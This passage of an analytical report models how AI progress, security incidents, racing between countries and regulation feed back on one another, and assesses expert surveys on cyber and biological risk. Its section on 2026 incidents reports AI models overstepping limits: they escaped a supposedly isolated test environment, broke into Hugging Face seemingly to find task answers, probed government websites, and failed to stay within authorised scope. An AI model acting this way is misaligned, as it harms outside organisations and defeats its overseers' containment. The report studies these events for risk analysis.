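Defenders can use the same models, and in software they can often use them first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That was about 14 times its average of 30 a month over the previous 14 months, when it fixed about 420 in total. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change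 both to better models and to the company's better techniques for directing them.

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations using Mythos Preview to secure their software recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and spending much more on older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

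Defenders gain more from a better model the longer they have it before attackers obtain an equally good one. Suppose defenders can find and fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers catch up after seven months, 21% of the flaws would remain, compared with 41% if they catch up after four. Shortening the lag from seven months to four would therefore nearly double the number of flaws attackers could find. AI also helps engineers write far more code, which brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep finding and fixing them.

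Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but this helps much less if an attacker's model can work out the flaw from the fix.

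More capable AI can therefore raise or lower $d$, the chance that defences fail. This chance falls for organisations that search their software for flaws early and update it quickly. It may rise for a hospital or small business that takes months to install updates, because each fix others publish could give attackers another way in. In biology, defenders have no update they can send to everyone within days.

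## How incidents and misuse slow or speed development

Harm from AI can slow development through a balancing loop, when companies respond by stopping training or governments respond by passing laws. It can also speed up development through a reinforcing loop, when organisations want better AI to defend themselves or a government decides to master a dangerous technology before a rival does.

The best-known incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it believed had no connection to the internet. Some of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable, according to Profile's Russian-language article *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The models found flaws in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for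 sharing AI models, apparently because its servers might hold the answers. They obtained a limited set of data and access to several accounts. Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, notes that some sceptics blamed careless engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt.

### A simulation of harm and regulation

In 2026, a team in the AI Safety Camp programme built a simulation of how harm leads to regulation. The first of its three layers, "Reality", contains the technical and market forces behind AI development. The second, "Perception", contains present and expected harms. The third, "Response", contains the politics through which companies, activists and a worried public shape domestic and international rules. Those rules then limit development in the first layer.

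The team describes four main mechanisms:

- Capability produces more capability, through better tools and more investment.
- Better AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced models to study, but it also gives them more powerful systems to control.
- Capability leads to loss of control and to costs for society, which anger the public, and public anger leads to regulation.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it. Faster growth also pays for more lobbying against limits.

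Every quantity in the simulation runs from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means full AGI. The simulation uses a continuous "incident rate" instead of separate incidents, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one shocking event.

A smaller companion model gives the condition for growth to stop. It compares how fast capacity accelerates with how fast the gap between capacity and its limits turns into new limits. A simple pair of equations produces the behaviour that the team reports, with $C$ for capacity and $L$ for the limits on it:

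$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = b(C-L)$$

The gap $C-L$ then grows at the rate $a-b$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the gap closes and capacity levels off. The table shows capacity when $a$ is 1 per year, capacity starts at 1, and there are no limits at first.

| Conversion rate $b$ | Capacity after 5 years | Capacity after 10 years | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 | 296 | Exponential |
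| 1 | 6 | 11 | Steady |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Levels off at 3 |

A larger starting gap would raise all these numbers but would not change the kind of growth.

These equations assume that limits respond immediately to the gap. If they respond to an earlier gap, even a high conversion rate may not be enough for capacity to settle. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 1.5, capacity settles only if the delay is shorter than about nine months. No conversion rate works if the delay exceeds $1/a$, which is about 1.4 times the doubling time of unlimited growth. If capacity is measured by the length of cyber tasks, which AISI found to double every 4.7 months, limits would have to respond within about 7 months. This threshold depends on the measure of capacity, and it can't be calculated this way for the ECI, which rises by a roughly constant number of points a year and so has no doubling time.

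The team also expects pressure to weaken at every step from harm to law. If there were four steps and each passed on 70% of the pressure, only 24% would remain. Some step therefore has to amplify the pressure, for example because the public reacts more strongly than the incident alone would justify, or because politicians act before voters demand it. The team thinks modest transparency laws could matter a great deal if they helped governments respond sooner to the next incident.

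The team acknowledges that it did not do a sensitivity analysis, in which it would have varied the parameters over reasonable ranges to see whether the results held. It cites a lack of time and the limitations of its tools, and agrees that if the results depend on precise parameter values, this would indicate an error in the model.

Critics of such simulations object that exact numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The team replies that giving a specific number doesn't imply confidence in it. Choosing numbers exposed assumptions its members had not noticed, so they found more unknowns as the work went on. They treat the output mainly as a check on consistency. These are good reasons to build the model, but not to trust its forecasts. The team also reconsidered the model's logic whenever a result seemed implausible, so a plausible result partly reflects what its members already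 believed.

### Why a disaster might not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is more pessimistic about the balancing loop and concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not deter countries from racing to AGI. The argument extends the earlier point, from the discussion of race models, that shared losses cancel out.

Two countries each decide whether to deploy AGI first, at a cost of $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AGI works as intended and is worth $V$, of which the second country receives a share $S$. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country $D$. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the expected payoffs of the leader and the follower as

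$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The shared loss, $(1-\pi)D$, cancels out, so going first is better than going second as soon as

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if $V$ exceeds $(I+(1-\pi)D)/((1-S)\pi)$, which is usually higher than the value above which a country deploys. Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, because a country there deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

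The table uses invented numbers: $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 0.6, and the second country gets nothing.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | AGI's value above which a country races | Value above which deployment pays for that country | Value above which it pays for both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 17 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 150 |

A warning shot that convinced both countries that a catastrophe would do twice as much harm would therefore leave the first threshold at 17 and widen the suicide region. It could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of working safely and its rival's only 50%, because each wants to go first partly to prevent the rival's mistake. The threshold is then 8 when the harm from a catastrophe is 50, and zero when it is 100.

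Tan's conclusion depends on his assumption that a warning shot raises the estimate of $D$. But an accident is also evidence about $\pi$, because it suggests that developers control their systems less well than they thought. If $\pi$ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 for both countries, the racing threshold in the table would double to 33. The fear of catastrophe would still cancel out, but each country would be less likely to get the prize. The higher threshold would make no difference if AGI were worth thousands.

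Tan also assumes that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan cites, let both sides choose restraint and find that it can last if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe the time before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The assumption that both sides can choose restraint would seem more realistic if each could check that the other had stopped.

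The remaining assumption is that the winner takes almost everything. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 50, if the second country received 40% of the value, the racing threshold would rise to 83 and the suicide region would disappear. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would be so dominant, and concludes from this and the high risk that racing is in nobody's interest.

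Tan makes an exception for harm that leads to laws, because a penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. If the leader lost an extra 20 when its AGI failed, the threshold would rise from 17 to 30. Eliminating the suicide region would take a penalty of twice $D$, which no country or company could pay if $D$ meant extinction. But a warning shot that led governments to impose a smaller penalty, or to share the prize, could still slow the race.

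### What the companies stopped

AI companies responded to the incidents of 2026 within weeks, and sometimes within a day. The table lists the main halts. The entries on Anthropic's summer pause come from its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and a July report by Anadolu Agency. The entry on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a September Reuters report on an article in The Wall Street Journal.

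| Response | Trigger | Delay | Scope | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's summer halt | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about the hacking skills of its Astra model | Up to five weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's September halt | A research model that gained limited internet access | About a day | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
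| Anthropic's summer pause | Apparently, its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Unclear, as the breaches began in April | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Unclear | A public release planned for October | No end date given |

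OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, until 28 August according to the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the summer. Anthropic's six-week delay in November doesn't belong in the table, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

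Linking a pause in training to the incident in that day's news can identify the wrong cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the September decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later said that training had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began around 20 September, five days before the disclosure, and OpenAI attributed it to a research model that had exploited a configuration error.

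OpenAI's two halts, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, add up to 6.8% of a year. If they had stopped all its progress, OpenAI would have lost about one ECI point, assuming a gain of 15 points a year. The actual loss was smaller because much of the research continued.

The wider response may have slowed development more than the halts did. OpenAI said that its stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. If the new monitoring, with its 20% overhead, covered a fifth of the company's compute, the company would lose about 3% of its compute every year, nearly as much as it would lose in a two-week halt.

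The halts are evidence of a balancing loop, but they don't refute Tan. Hugging Face suffered a small harm rather than a catastrophe, and OpenAI was deciding whether to keep training, a much smaller decision than whether to deploy AGI. Much of the damage also fell on OpenAI alone, through its reputation and the attention of lawmakers. Tan's model predicts that private losses of this kind do deter developers.

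### More demand for defensive AI

The same incidents gave OpenAI new uses for its models, and a company that relies on its models for defence has a safety reason to want better ones. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI also uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity, and expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models.

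Other companies also responded. Profile reports that after the break-in, more than 100 organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop security standards for AI agents. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, started the alliance. These standards may make AI safer without making it more capable, so the alliance's formation is weak evidence for the reinforcing loop.

A rough calculation suggests that demand for defence would have to be very large to make up for the halts within a year. On the earlier estimates, compute costs rise by 0.4% for each 1% rise in revenue, and 1% more training compute adds about 0.065 ECI points. At those rates, raising capability by one point would take nearly 50% more revenue. But extra demand can last for years after a halt ends, so the reinforcing response could still be larger in the long run. No published figures separate defensive spending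 caused by AI incidents from other spending on AI.

### Quick proposals and slow laws

Politicians proposed laws almost as quickly as the companies acted. On 23 July, ten days after the break-in ended, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and to models that use more than $100 million of computing power. A company that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, about 22% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026.

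Passing a law takes much longer. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that on 29 July, six days after the bill appeared, a Senate committee postponed its work on AI legislation until September because senators couldn't agree. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

| Government response | Relation to the July break-in | Scope | Position in late 2026 |
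| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced ten days after it | Largest developers | A bill, with no floor vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced ten days after it, from a June draft | Developers of frontier models | A sponsor was rewriting it on 1 December |
| White House accord | Signed 11 weeks after it | Six companies | Voluntary, with no stated end |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final before it | Frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
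| European Union's delay of high-risk duties | Proposed before it, in force two weeks after it | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Only the first of these is plainly a reaction to the break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and outside reviews, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on the same day as the kill-switch bill, but they had released a draft package with safety rules for the largest models on 4 June, more than a month before the break-in.

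The dates in New York and Europe come from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the incident did not cause or stop it.

The sources report no binding limits from Congress between the break-in and 1 December, despite the pressure for them. At AISI's doubling time, the length of cyber tasks that models can do would have doubled in the same period. In the terms of the AI Safety Camp model, people noticed the harm and proposed remedies within days, and most of the delay came afterwards. Passing a law could still suddenly speed up how quickly pressure leads to binding limits, so a few months without any don't establish the long-run rate.

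November's elections may bring that about. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Many communities oppose data centers over electricity costs, so some of that concern is unrelated to rogue agents. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response. The caucus could shorten the delay next time.

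A federal law might not tighten the limits. Saxena reports that the original package would override state laws on model development for three years and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Stricter state laws would remain in force under the version that one sponsor was rewriting in November. The same incident could therefore lead to more regulation or less, depending on which version passed.

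### The argument for staying ahead

President Trump rejected the calls for restraint. He said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and claimed that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Condon also reports that Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in the same week to share information about AI dangers, a small step towards cooperation.

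On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised that their AI would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This promise is good evidence that the incidents shaped the accord. At the same time, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly.

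Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead, with a report due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Nothing released at the time gave the force a role in enforcing the accord, and Trump had ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

The AI Safety Camp team predicts that voluntary promises can prevent binding rules by making them seem less necessary. Trump's position fits this prediction, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsor kept working on a stricter bill for two months after the accord, so the accord may have weakened the pressure for a law but did not remove it.

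Tan's model is about leaders who believe AI is dangerous and race anyway. A government that kept racing after a warning also seems to fit the model, but Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". A leader who sees no danger will race whether or not the losses cancel out, so his refusal to stop racing cannot confirm Tan's mechanism.

It is also doubtful that the incidents made the American government more eager to race. In June, before the break-in, Trump signed an order that was meant to keep the country the global leader in AI and that also set up voluntary vetting of advanced models. The argument for staying ahead therefore predated the break-in, and the record doesn't show whether the incidents strengthened it or only gave Trump more occasions to repeat it.

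### What might have happened anyway

Measuring the effect of an incident requires knowing what the same company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. OpenAI's summer halt had two triggers, and the early evidence about Astra's hacking skills might have led to stricter security even without the agent incident at Hugging Face. Political responses are hard to attribute for the same reason. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, repeats a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill.

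Comparing OpenAI with a rival that had no such incident would help only a little in estimating the incident's effect, because the incident may also change the rival's pace. PYMNTS contrasts OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Suppose OpenAI lost 5% of a year's progress and Meta gained 2% because it saw a chance to catch up. The comparison would put the effect at 7%, which is more than OpenAI lost and far more than the industry lost as a whole. If the incident had frightened Meta into slowing down too, the comparison would understate the effect. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace doesn't show whether incidents slowed development either, because progress might have been faster still without them.

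Estimating an elasticity would also require a count of incidents. If serious incidents had tripled in 2026 and reduced a developer's progress by 6.8%, the elasticity of progress with respect to incidents would be about −0.06. The tripling is hypothetical, and 6.8% is the upper limit for the loss from OpenAI's two halts alone. Companies also find more incidents when they search harder. The break-in prompted OpenAI to begin a review, after which it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so some of the increase in known incidents resulted from the response to the break-in.

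Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidents, not misuse. A developer that stops a misbehaving agent interrupts its own research, but a government that wanted to reduce misuse would more likely restrict access or punish users than slow development. As of early August, Buchanan found only one AI law that Congress had passed since January 2025. It punished users by making it a crime to share AI-generated deepfakes and "revenge porn", and it did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI.

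## What expert surveys say about the strength of the links

When no experiment or company record isolates a link, researchers can ask experts what they expect. To estimate the link's strength from the answers, they have to ask how likely an outcome is both with and without the suspected cause. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack within five years at 20%, and both call competition between AI developers very dangerous. One thinks the chance would fall to 5% if the competition stopped, while the other thinks it would stay near 20% because criminals already have the models they need. A survey that asks only how serious each risk is would get the same answers from both, although the first expert believes the link is strong and the second believes there is almost none.

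### Ratings of separate risks

Most questions in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are about how serious the risks are. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some were invited, some were recommended by a colleague, and others nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part.

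Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 68 rated competitive dynamics and 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. They answered once assuming no new precautions against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The table gives the average answers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

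| Risk | Severity without new precautions (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |

Before the second and third rounds, participants saw the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could then revise their own. The article reports the final ratings, but not how much they had changed. Written comments show that some participants changed their minds. One revised the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that many severe scenarios begin with companies cutting corners on safety. Others said they were keeping their earlier judgement. The researchers filled in each person's previous answers in advance,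 which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

These ratings are not enough to calculate the strength of the link from competition to cyberattacks. Ratings of 16.6% and 21.0% are consistent with the two kinds of catastrophe never occurring together, in which case a catastrophe from competition would rule out one from weapons or cyberattacks. They are equally consistent with every catastrophe from competition also involving weapons or cyberattacks. The chance of a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks would then be 100% given one from competition, and about 5% without one.

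The ratings for individual risks can't be added up to give an overall risk, because the survey did not measure how the risks are linked. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If the same few disasters accounted for all the ratings, it could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. One participant called competitive dynamics "upstream" of many other risks, but participants could not record such links on the rating scale.

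Comparing the two scenarios comes closer to measuring an effect. Participants estimated that pragmatic precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, and from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43%. But these reductions can't be attributed to any one link, because the precautions scenario changed every policy at once and the researchers described it so briefly that participants may have imagined quite different measures.

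### How AI skill changes the risk of an epidemic

Conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if a stated event has happened, are more useful here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

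They then asked participants to suppose that, by early 2026, AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A separate question asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They asked this with and without a package of safeguards, in which developers would keep leading models closed and block attempts to trick them into giving dangerous help, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

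The Forecasting Research Institute built its second survey around the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It asked 77 respondents how they would judge the risk of a similar outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models produced various results. The multipliers in the table are this report's own calculations from the medians.

| Supposition | Who answered | Change in the median risk for 2028 | Multiplier |
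| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 46 experts | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 46 experts | 0.3% → 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, but with safeguards added | 46 experts | 1.25% → 0.4% | 0.32 |
| 25% of novices with AI succeed in a new trial, and 5% without it | Experts and forecasters | 0.3% → 0.7% | 2.3 |
| 50% of novices succeed in a new trial | Experts and forecasters | 0.3% → 1.3% | 4.3 |

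The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). That reduction depends partly on keeping leading models closed, which helps only until open-weight models catch up. After that, it would depend more on the DNA companies.

The questions about a new trial are the most useful for a feedback calculation because they vary the novices' success rate. When that rate rises fivefold, respondents' estimate of the risk rises 2.3-fold, an elasticity of about 0.5. Between 25% and 50% success, the elasticity is about 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that risk is proportional to the number of capable people, which implies an elasticity of 1, so these respondents expected a weaker link, at least for the first rise in success.

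The link could be stronger for misuse alone, because the institute counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones in the second survey. If half of the 0.3% came from laboratory accidents that AI doesn't affect, a rise to 0.7% would mean that deliberate outbreaks had become 3.7 times as likely, instead of 2.3 times.

A ratio of medians can also be misleading. If three experts' estimates go from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.3%, and from 1% to 2%, the median estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, a factor of five. But the experts' individual multipliers are 15, 1 and 2, with a median of 2. Researchers who want to estimate a link's strength should therefore calculate each person's multiplier before combining them. Estimates of the risk itself also vary widely between people. In the second survey, the middle half of the initial answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

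### Whether automated research would speed up progress

METR (2025) worked with the same institute on a pilot survey about the research loop, with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. METR defined an expert as someone with experience in technical AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

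The main question was about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

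| Supposition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing AI succeed at such projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, whose median rose 2.3-fold while the experts' hardly changed. Success on shorter tasks of about a day would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts did respond when asked to suppose something stronger, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

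These multipliers understate how much the chance of acceleration differs between AI succeeding and failing, because the starting estimate already includes some chance of success. If the superforecasters gave AI a 25% chance of succeeding at the month-long projects, their answers would imply a 4.7% chance of acceleration if it failed. The ratio between the two cases would be 3.9 instead of 2.3.

METR also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year and a greater risk of disasters as bad as COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. The groups therefore disagreed much less about how strongly acceleration affects the risk than about the level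 of risk itself.

The experts and superforecasters may have imagined different things despite that agreement. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. METR calls the results suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but this doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the estimate covers one company and uses a more recent baseline.

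### When a condition is only a sign

A conditional probability can be high even if the condition causes nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breakthrough that makes every company's models much better. With the breakthrough, there is an 80% chance that companies shorten their safety tests and a 40% chance of a serious attack using AI. Without it, the chances are 20% and 10%. In this invented example, the breakthrough makes both shorter tests and attacks more likely, but the shorter tests have no effect on attacks.

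If companies shorten their tests, there is an 80% chance that the breakthrough has happened, so the chance of an attack is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If they don't shorten their tests, it is 16%. An expert who understood the situation perfectly would therefore say that an attack is about twice as likely after shorter tests, but a law that kept the tests long would leave the overall chance of an attack at 25%.

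The fivefold multiplier for biological risk may have the same problem. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. If it did so by early 2026, that would mean AI was improving faster than they had thought, in other skills as well, so some of the added risk could come from those other skills.

One remedy is to ask about both cases while holding the common cause fixed. In the example, an expert would put the chance of an attack at 40% with the breakthrough and 10% without it, whether or not companies shortened their tests. Another remedy is to describe an outside action, such as "Suppose a court ordered all developers to double their testing time". People can then consider the effect of longer tests instead of treating them as evidence about the industry.

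### Asking about every link

None of these surveys includes a conditional question about how rivalry changes safety effort or how incidents change the speed of development. A survey of the whole system would need precise, dated events that an outsider could check. "Competition intensifies" is too vague. A better event would be at least two of five named developers cutting their average testing time by a quarter during 2028, according to evaluators working inside them.

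Researchers can arrange the answers in a cross-impact table, with conditions in the rows and outcomes in the columns. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the chance of the outcome if the condition occurs, followed in brackets by the chance if it doesn't.

| Condition, with its own probability | Two developers cut testing in 2028 | An AI-led cyberattack costs $1 billion in 2029 | Best AI score passes a second mark by end of 2030 |
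| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best AI score passes a first mark by end of 2027 (40%) | 45% (20%) | 12% (5%) | 70% (31%) |
| Two developers cut testing in 2028 (30%) | – | 11% (6%) | 50% (45%) |
| An AI-led cyberattack costs $1 billion in 2029 (8%) | – | – | 35% (47%) |

Each person's answers have to be consistent. The first row implies that the overall chance of the cyberattack is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 5% = 7.8%, and the second row gives about the same. If someone gave the answers in the first row but put the overall chance at 15%, at least one answer would be wrong, and the researcher could ask again. Asking again is better than correcting the numbers automatically, because the person may have misunderstood the event.

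In the table, high capability in 2027 is a common cause that makes both shorter testing and the cyberattack more likely. Because of this, the first row implies that the chance of an attack would be about 9% after shorter testing and 7% otherwise, even if testing had no effect on attacks. The second row gives 11% and 6%, so shorter testing can account for only part of that difference.

The events need dates because conditional probabilities don't show which event causes the other. If learning that one event happened doubles the probability of a second, learning that the second happened also doubles the probability of the first. The table therefore puts causes before effects. Capability in 2027 affects rivalry and misuse, which affect capability in 2030, completing the loop.

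The causal map at the start has about 11 quantities, which form 110 ordered pairs. A survey covering every pair would need 220 conditional questions, two for each pair. Covering only the map's 12 rows would take 24 questions, but would miss any link that the map's designer had overlooked. To estimate elasticities, respondents would also have to give amounts for some questions, such as how much a company would cut testing if a rival's lead grew from two months to four.

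### How far to trust the answers

Experts have recently underestimated how well AI does on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best virologists by April 2025, within months of the first biological survey and years before most participants expected it. The two organisations thought AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

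The forecasters underestimated how soon AI would have the relevant knowledge but overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Before the results of the laboratory trial, the median respondent predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Correcting only for the underestimate would make the danger look nearer without lowering the estimated strength of the link from knowledge to harm.

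Accurately predicting a level, such as a success rate, is different from accurately estimating the strength of a link. The Forecasting Research Institute found that virologists' predictions of success rates were the least accurate and superforecasters' were the most accurate, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI | Implied multiplier |
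| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do, but their implied multiplier for AI help was the closest to the trial's result. Forecasters who are good at predicting how often things happen may therefore still misjudge what causes them. The trial was small, so its multiplier is also uncertain.

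People may also react less to real news than to imagined news. The second survey took place after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median risk was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's unconditional figure. If the first survey's conditional answers described how people update, the second survey's median should have been closer to 1.5%. The two panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3, so the comparison is only a reason for caution about the conditional answers. When researchers showed the second panel the disappointing trial results, 26 people lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

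Who takes part also affects the answers. People worried about AI may be more likely to join a survey about its dangers, and the Delphi participants rated risks they had chosen to study. Only nine of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. Staff at these companies have a stake in the answers, but they also know best how managers respond to a rival's launch.

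Adding participants to a survey does not remove errors they all share. If the errors of the 68 people who rated competitive dynamics had a correlation of 0.3, their average would be about as precise as that of three independent experts. The interval of 12.0% to 21.6% in the Delphi study mainly reflects differences between participants, so it would not reflect a mistake they all made. Discussion can make shared errors even harder to detect. In the second biological survey, the range of outbreak forecasts narrowed after respondents saw both the trial results and each other's answers. The trial results were new evidence, but the respondents' answers may have rested on the same assumptions.

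Forecasts that can be checked soon would show which experts to trust. Respondents expected 7% of novices to succeed in a repeat of the laboratory trial using 2026 AI models, and 11% using 2030 models. A trial with about 75 people in each group could show that a forecast was far off, but it couldn't distinguish a success rate of 7% from one of 5%.

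## How uncertainty about feedback is carried into an estimate

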